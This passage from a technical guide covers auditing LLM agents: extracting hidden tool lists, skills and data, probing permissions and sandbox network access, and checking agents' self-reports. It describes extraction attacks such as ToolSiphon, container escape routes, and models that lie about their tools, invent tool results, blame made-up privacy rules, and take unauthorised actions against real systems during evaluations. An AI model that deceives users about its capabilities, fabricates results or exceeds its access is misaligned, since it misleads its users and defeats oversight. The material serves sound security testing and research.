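Samson limited each run to five cycles and attributes the lower detection rates on the extended agent to this limit. This is plausible, since the program most often missed the tools it tended to discover last. Running the test again with a higher limit would check the explanation directly, but it would take more queries. Version 0.2.0 of the program also stops early if a cycle adds or changes nothing. This saves money, but a cycle might add nothing only because the agent repeated itself.

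The program also recorded some tools twice or under garbled names. In 3 of 20 runs, for instance, it listed a function called "checkGetUserTransactions". The version Samson tested did not update its earlier entries as it learned more about a tool, so anyone counting entries would have overestimated the number of tools. The current version merges repeated descriptions of the same function. It also gives each function a stable identifier, so a tester can compare the lists from two runs or two versions of an agent.

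These detection rates may not carry over to an agent whose operator has told it not to reveal its tools. The program's documentation still lists getting past guardrails as a feature for contributors to add. The results also rely on the agents' own reports of their tools. Samson could score those reports because he knew which tools each test agent had, but on the bank's assistant the program would produce only a list of claims for the tester to check.

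### Tools that belong to other agents

Agent Interrogator does not question a tool that is another agent, though its documentation also lists this as future work. If the bank had moved refunds to a sub-agent, the program might record "fee disputes" as one function and miss `issue_refund`.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to recover the tools of every agent in a system whose users see only the last agent's reply. For this to work, a question has to reach the right agent, that agent has to disclose its tools, and the disclosure has to survive in the final reply:

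P(extract) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(retain)

An attack that is fairly likely to succeed at each step can still have poor odds overall. With an 80% chance at each of three steps, for example, it would succeed only 51% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on 810 synthetic systems of three to six agents. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1 for recovering the number of agents, depending on the model, but was much less accurate at identifying their tools. Average accuracy for tools ranged from 35% with GPT-4o-mini to 71% with Llama 3.1 70B, and individual combinations of model, layout and subject ranged from 9% to 96%. They attribute the errors to agents' poor understanding of their own tools, which leads agents to list tools they don't have and omit ones they do.

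These figures probably overstate how much an outsider could learn. The researchers matched each recovered name to the most similar entry in a pool of known tools, and they had built the systems from just 21 tools. An outsider without that pool would have to work out what an inaccurate name referred to. At the bank, she might learn that a fee-dispute agent exists well before she learns what it can do.

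### How many runs are enough

Repeating the questions helps if a tool turns up in some runs and not others. Let p be the chance that one run finds the tool. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

Samson's program found one Gmail function in 45% of runs, so the chance that n runs all miss it is 0.55^n. That is about 5% for five runs and less than 1% for eight. If the program found each of the three harder Gmail functions independently of the others, five runs would find all three about 93% of the time.

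However, the 45% is an estimate from 20 runs. Nine successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 68%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 23%, there is a 12% chance that all eight runs would miss the function, and the tester would need 12 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Treating the runs as independent is also a strong assumption. A service outage can ruin several runs in a row. If an agent always described its tools in the same order, a limit on cycles could cut off the same tools every time, and repeating the run would never find them. Raising the limit or starting from a different topic would help more.

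A tester doesn't know p, the chance that a tool appears in a given run, for tools she hasn't found, but the tools she has found give some indication of whether she has missed any. If several of them appeared in only one run, others have probably appeared in none. She has less reason to expect more tools of the same kind if every tool appeared in nearly every run.

The control agent needs a similar calculation. Zero invented tools in 20 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. Let q be the chance that a run reports at least one invented tool. The largest q that would still produce 20 clean runs 5% of the time satisfies:

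(1 − q)^20 = 0.05

This gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so Samson's result rules out a higher rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 clean runs. By the same calculation, the true detection rate for any one of the nine functions that the program found every time could be as low as 86%.

The control also tests only one kind of false entry, where an agent with no tools claims to have one. Such an agent may easily report that it has none, while an agent with several banking tools has more to draw on when inventing a plausible extra one.

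Wang and colleagues removed invented tools by repeating their attempts and keeping only the tools that appeared in several of them. This filter can also remove real but rarely listed tools that repetition would otherwise help find. Suppose the tester runs the program five times and keeps only the tools that appear in at least three runs. A real tool with a 45% chance of appearing in each run would be kept only 41% of the time, although it would appear in at least one run 95% of the time. She would do better to keep every candidate at first and then check the rare ones individually.

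A tester cannot find a tool that never loads in her sessions, no matter how many runs she does. Her chance p of seeing it in any run is zero, so her chance of missing it in all n runs, (1 − p)^n, is always 1. The bank might offer the tool only to business customers, or the software might load it only when a customer reports a death in the family. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank has a tool reserved for business accounts. After fifty runs from her personal account, her estimate should still be 10%, because she would have seen the same results whether or not the tool existed. She needs to change the conditions, by using a different account or bringing a different kind of problem.

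### What a tool does and what lies behind it

A tool's name and parameters do not fully describe its behaviour. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tools that are poorly documented or hard to describe. In one test, an agent must choose among chess tools that take the same input but use engines of very different strengths. The tools look interchangeable, and the agent can learn the difference only by using them and observing the results. At the bank, the definition of `issue_refund` might not show whether it moves the money immediately or opens a ticket for a clerk.

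Some agents also have skills, which are packages of instructions for a recurring task, sometimes with templates or scripts. The agent always sees a skill's name and description, but loads the full instructions only when it selects the skill. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 120 requests to extract those instructions through the public interface, and tested them across three commercial agent architectures and five models. They often extracted the instructions easily. Their defences reduced leakage substantially but did not prevent it. A skill's instructions may be more informative to a tester than its name, since they can specify which tools the agent uses and in what order.

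Other tools draw on a collection of data. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, an August 2026 paper from Shandong University, tests how much of such a collection an outsider could rebuild from the agent's answers. The agent may hinder the paper's attack, ToolSiphon, by answering from a different tool with a similar purpose, or by shortening a detailed question to a word or two before searching, so that many different questions return the same records. ToolSiphon adapts its questions to the target tool and to earlier answers, and makes each one look like an ordinary request for help.

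Each test agent had ten tools: the target, two with related purposes and seven unrelated ones. The researchers sampled 200 records from each of six collections, including medical consultations, marketing emails and legal statutes, and allowed 200 questions per attack. The attacker knew roughly what the target tool did. ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the records when the attacker also had rough descriptions of the other tools, and 66.3% without them. The best earlier method, adapted to the same setting, recovered 47.0% and 42.2%, respectively.

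Ordinary use also exposed a lot of data. On the medical tool, 200 expert-level questions from a public test set recovered 41% of the records and 1,000 recovered 53%, while ToolSiphon recovered 82% with 200.

Allowing one question per record is generous to the attacker, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a large database. When the researchers enlarged the collection but still asked 200 questions, performance held steady up to 500 records and declined at 700 and 1,000. An attacker would need far more questions to copy a collection of a million records, although she might want only a small part of it.

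Filtering individual questions gave limited protection, because each can look harmless on its own even if the series is harmful. A filter for suspicious words reduced recovery on the medical tool from 82% to 77%, and an instruction telling the agent to refuse extraction requests reduced it to 58%. ToolSiphon also worked against private agents with a similar instruction, which the researchers built on three commercial platforms, GPTs, Coze and Dify.

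Access control inside the tool was much more effective. The researchers divided each collection into three membership levels, and the software behind the tool filtered records by the user's account. ToolSiphon recovered nothing above the attacker's level in any of nine tests, but it still recovered an average of 68.6% of the records the attacker was allowed to see.

Many tools may lack such filtering. The researchers had GPT-5.1 read the public documentation of 4,626 tools that return information, and 56.2% of the tools had no documented restrictions by user, role, document or record. In a separate review of the code of 735 Dify plugins, 76.2% contained no such restrictions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the service behind a tool may enforce restrictions that don't appear in the tool's documentation or the plugin's code.

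At the bank, a properly filtered `list_transactions` would give the tester only her own transactions, however she phrased the request. But suppose the assistant also had a tool for searching the staff manual on fees, and the bank had given it access to the whole manual. She might then learn the $50 refund limit from the manual, even though it isn't in the system prompt.

She might not be able to tell which tool supplied the information, though. The Shandong researchers replaced both related tools with ones that had the same function as the target but held different records. The overall reconstruction score fell from 0.75 to 0.13, largely because ToolSiphon mixed records from the different sources. Two tools that do the same job can look like one from outside, so an inventory can also miss a tool for this reason.

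### Giving each user a separate tool list

An agent can reveal a tool by refusing to use it. tianpan.co's *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call*, a blog post on agent authorisation, gives an example similar to the bank's. A user on a free plan asks for a refund, and the agent replies that only managers can issue one. The refusal is correct, but the user now knows that the agent's software can issue refunds and which role she would need. Clarifying questions can also reveal tools. An agent that asks whether to delete a record permanently or recoverably has disclosed one of the function's options. According to the post, most agents leak on 15–40% of probes when first tested, but it gives no data for this, so the figure deserves little weight.

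The remedy is to filter the list before the model sees it, as AWS's gateway does for tools that its rules would always block. At the start of each turn, the software checks which tools this user may call in this situation and gives the model only their definitions. The operator also has to keep the other tools' names and parameters out of the system prompt, or the model could still repeat them.

Filtering makes it harder to save money through prompt caching, in which a provider processes the opening of a prompt once and reuses the work for later requests that begin with the same text. Tool definitions are often part of that opening, so users with different tool lists can't share a cached copy. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, partly to improve caching. A bank with three classes of customer could keep three cached versions,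 so the extra cost would probably be small, but it would rise if the list depended on many details of each session. The operator must also ensure that a cached list never reaches a user with different permissions, since that would bring back the leak.

An assistant that knows nothing about managers' refunds is also somewhat less helpful, because it can't tell a customer that a manager might be able to help unless the bank writes that advice into its instructions.

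Filtering wouldn't solve the bank's original problem either. The bank wants to hide refunds from customers who are entitled to them, but the assistant needs `issue_refund` in its list to serve those customers. A filter could hide a separate tool that managers use for larger refunds. The tester then wouldn't see the refusals that might have revealed that tool, so she would need a manager's account or the bank's configuration to find it.

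The bank would still have to check permissions when the model requests a refund, because the filter could have a bug or planted text could lead the model to request a tool that wasn't on its list.

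## Working out what an agent is permitted to do

Once the tester has found `issue_refund`, she still doesn't know whose fees it will refund, how large those fees can be, or whether it will work for her at all.

### What a tool list leaves open

A permission relates five things: a user u, a tool t, an action a, a resource r and a condition c. For each combination, the software either allows the call or does not:

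allowed(u, t, a, r, c) = yes or no

At the bank, a personal customer (u) may use `issue_refund` (t) to refund in full (a) a late fee on her own account (r), provided that the fee is at most $50 and no more than 90 days old (c).

A tool list gives only the tool, t, and only for the user whose session produced the list. Suppose the bank has three classes of customer and can refund a fee in full or in part. The account may belong to the customer, to the customer and a spouse, or to a stranger. The fee may be above or below $50, and older or newer than 90 days. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations for one tool. The presence of `issue_refund` on the list suggests that the bank allows at least one combination, but doesn't show which.

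Besides allowing or refusing a call, some agents can ask a person first. In Claude Code, an operator can write rules that allow a call, deny it or require approval. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the software checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require approval, then the allow rules. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat what an agent can access and when it must ask as separate settings, and a tester has to distinguish them too. If the bank's assistant displays a button to confirm a refund, she has learned that it can prepare one, but the ledger might still reject the refund after she clicks.

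### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which of the five parts matters, the tester can keep the task the same and change one thing. She might ask for the same refund from a personal account and a business account, which tests the user. She might ask about a fee on the account she is logged into, then about a fee on another account she owns, which tests the resource. She can describe the same fee in a complaint or a casual question, or ask for the refund before and after the assistant has looked up the transaction.

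Changes of wording are especially useful because the permission check sees the tool call and not the conversation. If one phrasing gets the refund and another doesn't, the model's judgement probably made the difference. (The wording could also have led the model to write a different call, with the wrong amount for example, so this isn't certain.)

Models' responses vary from run to run, so one success from one account and one failure from another are weak evidence that the accounts have different permissions. Suppose a tester makes three requests from a business account and three from a personal one, and only the business requests succeed. If the account made no difference, three successes among six requests would all come from the business account one time in 20. With five requests from each account, the equivalent result would occur one time in 252.

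These figures assume that nothing else differs between the accounts, which is hard to arrange at a bank, since the business account may be older or hold more money. Each refund also changes the account being tested, because the fee is gone and the next request needs a new one. If the bank allows one courtesy refund a year, her later requests will fail because the first succeeded, and she could easily blame the wording. She should start a new chat each time and alternate between accounts, so that a software update halfway through doesn't affect only one of them.

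### What comes back

The result of each request falls into one of five classes. Some classes are much easier to recognise if the product displays a trace, a record of the agent's steps.

| Result | What the tester may see | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A refusal in the model's own words, with no tool call in the trace | The model did not try this time | Whether the software would have allowed the call |
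| The platform blocks the call | An attempted call, then a standard error message | A rule covers this call by this route | Whether another route or account would work |
| The tool's server denies the call | An error from the service behind the tool | The call probably reached the service, which did not accept it | Whether a different login would work |
| The call fails silently | An empty result, a missing item, or a claim of success with no effect | Very little | Whether the cause was a rule, a fault or a lack of anything to find |
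| The action succeeds | A credit on her statement, or a request in her own server's logs | The agent could do this, for this user, at this time | Whether the operator meant to allow it, and what else would work |

The same rule can produce both an explicit denial and a silent failure. The developer Pete Freitag configured Claude Code's software to deny access to a file of passwords and settings. When he asked the agent to read the file, he got a permission-denied error. When he asked it to list the folder, the file was missing from the list. Someone who saw only the list would have concluded that the file didn't exist. Freitag knew it existed because he had put it there. A tester therefore has good reason to plant a file or record of her own before looking for silent failures.

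It can also be hard to tell where an error came from. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, described his tests of the container (an isolated environment on the provider's computers) in which Claude runs code. His web requests all seemed to fail with a 403 error, the standard code for "forbidden". A website can send that code itself, but so many identical failures suggested a proxy, an intermediary that handles all the traffic. Then he successfully installed a software package from the internet. He inferred that Anthropic had approved a short list of sites, found that GitHub was also on it, and later discovered that Anthropic had published the whole list. He was right about the mechanism, and his earlier requests had failed because they went to sites that weren't on the list.

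### Limits in the instructions and limits in the software

When the model declines an action, the limit may exist only in its instructions. Willison (2026) reposted an account from a user who had told OpenClaw, a personal agent, to confirm before acting. It began deleting the user's inbox anyway. No software enforced the approval step, so the agent was in effect permitted to delete mail without approval.

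The tester can look for signs of whether the bank's ledger enforces a limit or only the system prompt states it. If the ledger enforces a $50 limit, a $50 refund will pass and a $51 refund will fail, whatever reason she gives. If the limit is only in the system prompt, the outcome is more likely to depend on her reason. If she knows that a $30 refund succeeds and a $100 refund fails, she could narrow the limit to about a dollar in six more attempts by testing the midpoint each time. A customer would need six real fees of the right sizes to do this, so it is more practical for an auditor with a test system.

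Even a precise limit does not prove that software enforces it, since a good model may follow a numerical instruction very consistently. A trace in which the model attempts a call and gets an error is better evidence, because it shows the software blocking the call.

According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell but not the built-in file-reading tool, which has its own permission rules. An auditor who finds that the agent can't open a file through the shell therefore has to try the file-reading tool as well.

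### ChatGPT's undocumented container

OpenAI had substantially upgraded the container in which ChatGPT runs code, and Willison could find no documentation of the change. In January 2026, he used several of these methods to work out what the container could do, as he describes in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026).

He started with an ordinary question about air quality in Los Angeles. In the summary of ChatGPT's reasoning, he noticed a plan to fetch a spreadsheet with a tool called `container.download`, which he had never heard of. This was only a lead, because a model can plan to use a tool it doesn't have.

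He then asked ChatGPT about the tool. It replied that the tool takes a web address and a file path, downloads whatever is at the address, and saves it in the container. This was a self-report, but it was specific enough for him to test.

For the test, Willison had ChatGPT download a file from a server whose logs he could read. The logs recorded a request from an internet address in Microsoft's cloud in Iowa, labelled as coming from ChatGPT. Anyone can fake that label, but the request also arrived when he had asked for it, which is stronger evidence. He could not tell from the logs which tool had made the request or whether the file had reached the container, but he reports that further experiments confirmed the tool behaved as described.

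Finally, he tested whether text planted on a web page could trick ChatGPT into sending private data to an attacker by adding the data to the end of a web address, which he was worried about. When he asked ChatGPT to build such an address and download from it, ChatGPT reported the error "url not viewed in conversation before". The download tool would fetch an address only if the user had entered it in the conversation or ChatGPT had already opened it there with its browsing tool.

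Willison had found a condition, one of the five parts of a permission, and it depends on the order of steps. ChatGPT's description of the tool included the address and file path but not this condition. The model relayed the error to him, so it may have misquoted it. A tester could check the rule by having the agent try to download a harmless file from her own server before and after opening the file's address. If the rule is as stated, only the second download should work.

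Willison also tried the browsing tool, which accepted a short constructed address but blocked a longer one containing earlier messages. He concluded that the arrangement was probably safe but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could defeat it.

Whether ChatGPT's container could reach the internet depended on the route. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports that web requests from Python and other user code failed entirely, while the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages worked through OpenAI's internal proxies. `container.download` was a separate, privileged route for some public addresses. An auditor who tried only a web request or only a package install would therefore have misjudged the container's access.

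In one of his package installs, ChatGPT ran the installer, which failed silently, then looked in the folder and found no packages. It ran the installer again with the output visible, and this time the output showed 41 packages added. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt might have wrongly recorded package installs as forbidden.

When Willison had ChatGPT explore the container, it reported settings that pointed the installers to the proxies, which explained how the installs worked. The settings also listed sources for Rust and Docker software, although neither was installed. He thought these might hint at future features. Settings are good evidence of what an operator has prepared, but a tester still has to try an action to learn whether it works.

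Willison suspected that he was seeing a preview for selected users, so he switched to a free account and repeated some of his experiments. He found the new features there too, which made a limited preview much less likely, although two accounts can't represent every plan and country.

### Working out what ChatGPT Work can do

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer tasks, on July 9, 2026. The name covers products with different access. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, OpenAI said that Work on the web and on phones runs in the cloud, while Work in the desktop app can also use local files and programs with the user's permission. A finding about one product's access therefore may not apply to the other.

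Willison noticed in July that switching the phone app from Chat to Work removed the container's restriction on internet access. The app was the same in both modes, so the comparison shows that access depends on the mode. But switching also changes the choice of models and the available tools, so it is unclear which part of the mode is responsible.

Willison (2026) published a fuller account, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, on August 30. By then, package installs in Chat no longer seemed to work, seven months after he had confirmed them. In Work, the user could restrict the container to a list of approved sites, but by default it appeared to allow all sites. Work sessions also shared files: Willison could see 171 folders from his own sessions, and an edit made in one session appeared immediately in the others. But a web server running in one session was unreachable from another. A list of tools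 would not reveal which resources the sessions shared.

After publishing, Willison asked Work to build a website documenting all its tools. By his account, it listed 223, including six from MCP servers he had connected himself. He had already watched Work load pages and run code on them in a full Chrome browser, but the only browser-related tool listed was for searching, opening pages and clicking links. Suspecting that something was missing, he also asked for the agent's skills. There were 44, and according to the one for controlling the browser, the agent does so by running JavaScript through a general-purpose tool. The list of tools may have been accurate, but nobody could have known from the general-purpose tool's name that it gave access to a browser.

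OpenAI doesn't publish Work's tool descriptions, so Willison had no official list to check the 223 against. The count remains a self-report, though he directly confirmed the features he used. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, based on several days of trying to understand the product, also reports that the web and phone versions differed from the desktop one.

### One success and a hundred refusals

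Willison's August post first listed scheduled prompts among the features that Chat lacked, but he later added that they seemed to work there too. His findings about what Work could do needed no such correction. Findings that a feature is missing can generally be expected to need correction more often than findings that one is present.

As with tool lists, it is much harder to prove that an agent lacks a permission than that it has one. One refund shows that the assistant can refund a fee, but repeated refusals only put an upper limit on how often that request succeeds. After 100 independent refusals, the limit is about 3%, with 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for repeated runs. It doesn't apply to a different request, another route to the same function, or the same request after some earlier step.

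Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), for example, reported in March that ChatGPT's supposedly isolated container had a hidden path to the public internet. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). That was less than four weeks after Willison's tests, so the path may well have been open while his ordinary web requests were failing, although his results were accurate for the routes he tried.

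Some refusals are stronger evidence of a limit than others. If twenty phrasings all lead the agent to attempt the same call and get the same software error, another phrasing probably won't help, and the tester can reasonably move on to other routes. If the agent politely refuses twenty times without attempting the call, she learns much less about what the software would allow.

A successful test result applies only to the user, resource and conditions tested, and it can go out of date, as the result for package installs in Chat did. An auditor should record when she ran each test and from what kind of account, and repeat the important tests before relying on their results.

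### When the test uses the permission

The most convincing way to show that an agent can delete a record is to have it delete one, but this kind of test can do real harm. If a tester tries to get the bank's assistant to refund a stranger's fee, a successful test would move that person's money. Asking the assistant whether it could issue the refund is safer, but the answer would be another self-report.

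Test accounts avoid much of this problem. A tester with two accounts of her own can log into one and ask about a fee on the other, so if the bank's controls fail, only her own data is exposed. One account isn't enough for this kind of test. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a covert channel between different users' accounts in ChatGPT's sandbox, and a tester with only one account could not have shown that it crossed between users.

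The tester can also put an invented decoy record with a unique phrase in the second account and check whether the phrase ever appears in the first. If it does, she knows it came from the second account, and no real customer's information has leaked.

She can also ask the agent to read data before asking it to change anything, and try a $1 fee before a $50 one. If the agent asks for confirmation, that shows it was ready to act, but not that the action would have gone through. She can then decline and see whether the agent respects her answer.

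These precautions make the tests less realistic. A new account with invented transactions may fall under stricter rules than an old one, or trigger a fraud check that ordinary customers never face. The bank could reduce this problem with test accounts that copy the permissions of real ones, but a customer probing without its help can't do that. She may also face legal risks if a test reaches data she has no right to see.

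### When the insiders are wrong

An operator's own staff can also be wrong about what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

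Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026. A tester who recovered the prompt word for word would have read that there was no internet access, and the staff would have wrongly confirmed it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet before the exercises began would have helped reveal the problem. A single harmless request to a server the tester controlled might have been enough, since one success proves that a path exists. A failed request would have been much weaker evidence that no path existed, as ChatGPT's hidden path shows.

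Anthropic says its first review relied on an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed some. Anthropic found the missed runs, and a fourth incident dating from January, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, but Anthropic needed two attempts to establish which runs had been online, even with complete transcripts.

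An agent's ability to reach the internet also doesn't show whether anyone meant to allow it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own misconfigured exercises from one run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In that exercise, the testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it also took unauthorised actions. A network test would have given the same result in both cases, so only the testers' records or account could show which connection was a mistake.

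The models' accounts of their surroundings were also unreliable. One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. In July, relying largely on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic said they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

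## Checking an agent's description of itself

Anthropic could check its models' accounts against complete transcripts, but the bank's tester can see only the chat. When the assistant says it can or can't refund a fee, she has to decide how much to trust the answer.

### When an answer counts as evidence

A self-report is evidence of a tool only if an agent with the tool is more likely to give that report than an agent without it. Let H be the claim that the bank's assistant has a refund tool, and R the reply "yes, I can refund fees". The strength of the reply as evidence is the ratio:

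P(R | H) / P(R | not H)

The ratio's numerator is the hit rate and its denominator is the false-alarm rate. If they are equal, the reply provides no evidence either way, however confident it sounds.

One reason an answer can be wrong is that the assistant is lying. If it has the definition of `issue_refund` in its input and denies having the tool, that is a lie, and it lowers the hit rate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models of the time were quite prone to lying under pressure. An instruction not to mention refunds is a mild form of such pressure.

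An assistant raises the false-alarm rate when it confabulates, filling a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention. It also raises the rate when it repeats a description from its training data that was true of some other assistant. The JustAsk targets that named the wrong developer were probably repeating training data.

A tester usually learns little from a refusal to answer. However, if an assistant freely says that it has no mortgage tool but won't discuss whether it has a refund tool, the difference is some evidence that it has a refund tool.

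The tester can't see which of these produced a given sentence. If the service displays the model's reasoning, the cause is sometimes visible there. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to work through some code exactly as written and give the result. They report that the model's reasoning on requests like this frequently shows intentional deception. Without visible reasoning, the same false claim could be an honest mistake or an attempt to please the user.

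### How often agents invent tool use

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code with tools it didn't have. Another o3 user said the model claimed to have spent a whole weekend reading documents that it had read in 36 seconds. That lie had no obvious benefit for the model. A person might well have spent a weekend on the same job, so the model may have been writing what a person would write.

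The rate of false claims depends heavily on the situation. TechInformed quotes OpenAI as finding deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives similar average rates of covert actions across 24 test environments, 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. But on a test with missing images, OpenAI found deception rates of 86.7% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5, according to PC Gamer. A tester who asks about a hidden tool may also be asking about something that isn't there, so the rates for ordinary use probably understate how often she will get a false answer.

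Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how often models invent tools. For each of 296 tools, they generated questions that only that tool could answer, such as the current time in a particular town. They then gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B erred 5.1% of the time with no tools and 46.6% with an irrelevant one. With reasoning on, the rates were 8.8% and 50.7%.

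The higher rates include attempts to use the irrelevant tool, so they don't measure invention alone. They still suggest that the clean result from Samson's control agent may not hold for an agent with a few banking tools.

Yin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason before calling tools. Its error rate when it had no tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate to 41.4%. The reasoning version also learned the training task better, so some of the difference may come from how much the training changed the model.

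The software around a model can also cause an agent to invent results. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The models reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' runs, in 462 cases because the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together and the software delivered the answer without running the request. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls. When an agent invents results, the fault is therefore in the product, but not necessarily in its model.

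Careful reading doesn't reliably catch invented answers. Gurram had three people label a sample of answers. They knew the tasks but not the correct results, and they accepted eight plausible answers from agents that had run nothing.

Most of the models in these experiments were old by late 2026, so the rates may be quite different for the bank's assistant.

### Broken tools and invented rules

An agent can also call a real tool and misreport what happened. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that always returned something unusable. It gave a false value or a false reason on 14.1% of 688 questions. It never did so when the tool returned an explicit error, but did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

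That last figure probably overstates the danger, because it includes replies that repeated the marker as if it were the value, and a customer would notice if the assistant said her balance was "[REDACTED]". But she could rarely have recognized an invented balance from the model's tone, since only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and cautioned that it might be wrong.

Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding a system prompt instruction that required the model to state, before answering, whether the tool had returned a usable value. A tester could ask for the same statement in her own message, although the researchers didn't test it there.

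An agent's false explanations matter most when the question is about its permissions. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models tools that failed silently, then looked for replies that blamed a policy or privacy rule that didn't exist. With a neutral system prompt, 1 of 396 replies did this. With a general instruction to protect privacy and data security, 15 of 380 did (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records and none concerned financial tools, so the problem may be rarer in banking.

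The 3.95% is the chance that the assistant gives a false excuse when a tool is broken. The share of privacy excuses that are false is a different figure, and it could be much lower at a bank with many real privacy rules and few broken tools. Even so, if the assistant cites a privacy rule, the tester should record the claim and look for other evidence before recording that the rule exists.

### Why five matching answers may be worth only one

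Suppose the tester asks in five separate chats whether the assistant can refund fees, and it says yes each time. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before asking, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the assistant has a refund tool. She assumes that an assistant with the tool would say yes 60% of the time, since its instructions discourage it from mentioning refunds, and that one without the tool would say yes 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after one yes is:

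P(H | R) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.24 / 0.33 ≈ 73%

If the assistant had said no, her estimate would have fallen to 0.16 / 0.67, or about 24%. A denial is weaker evidence than an admission here because she expects assistants with the tool to deny it fairly often.

If the five answers were independent, each yes would multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, and five would multiply them by 1,024, raising her estimate to 99.9%. But the same model with the same instructions may make the same plausible guess in every chat. In the extreme case, 15% of assistants without the tool claim to have it every time, and 60% of those with it admit it every time. The last four answers then add no information, and her estimate stays at 73%.

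The truth is probably somewhere in between, and five matching answers don't tell her where. JustAsk's agreement score has the same weakness.

She would learn more by checking her assumed false-alarm rate of 15%. She could ask the assistant about plausible tools that the bank almost certainly doesn't have, such as one for cancelling another bank's cards. If the assistant claims to have several of them, 15% is too low.

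Better still, she could ask for a refund. Suppose a credit would appear within a day 50% of the time if the tool exists, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, because a clerk or nightly job might issue one anyway. Seeing a credit within a day would raise her estimate that the tool exists from 40% to about 94%.

### Counting tokens

A credit is useful because the agent doesn't write it. The same is true of server logs, and of the token counts that many providers report for billing. A tester who has the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can count the tokens in her own message and subtract:

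surplus = input tokens the provider reports − input tokens the tester counts

Her count has to include the markers that the model's official template puts around each message. If the surplus is the same for different messages, the provider has probably added some fixed text, such as a system prompt.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 75 endpoints offered through OpenRouter. The researchers sent each endpoint four short inputs three times each. They could only test models with public tokenizers, which ruled out most of the 358 endpoints listed. Based on the two most realistic inputs, 44% of the tested endpoints departed from the model's official template.

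Only nine of the 33 endpoints that make up the 44% showed a steady surplus of tokens, so the figure does not mean that 44% had hidden prompts. The other 24 reported too few tokens, gave different counts for identical requests, or had a difference that varied with the input. The nine surpluses were small: 25, 12, 7 and 6 tokens at four endpoints, and one token at each of the other five. Twenty-five tokens could hold a sentence of instructions, but one token might be just an extra formatting marker.

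A surplus shows that the provider added text and roughly how much, but not what the text is. The provider also produces the count, so it could hide a prompt by not counting it.

The bank's chat window doesn't show token counts, but suppose the bank also offers the assistant through an interface that does. The tester sends the same greeting from a personal account and a business account, and the bank reports 1,900 input tokens for the first and 2,300 for the second (invented numbers). The extra 400 tokens could be the definition of a tool reserved for businesses, or just longer instructions about tone. Because her message is the same both times, she can compare the counts without a tokenizer. The message must not trigger any tool calls, since the count might then include tool results and several passes through the model.

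### Response times

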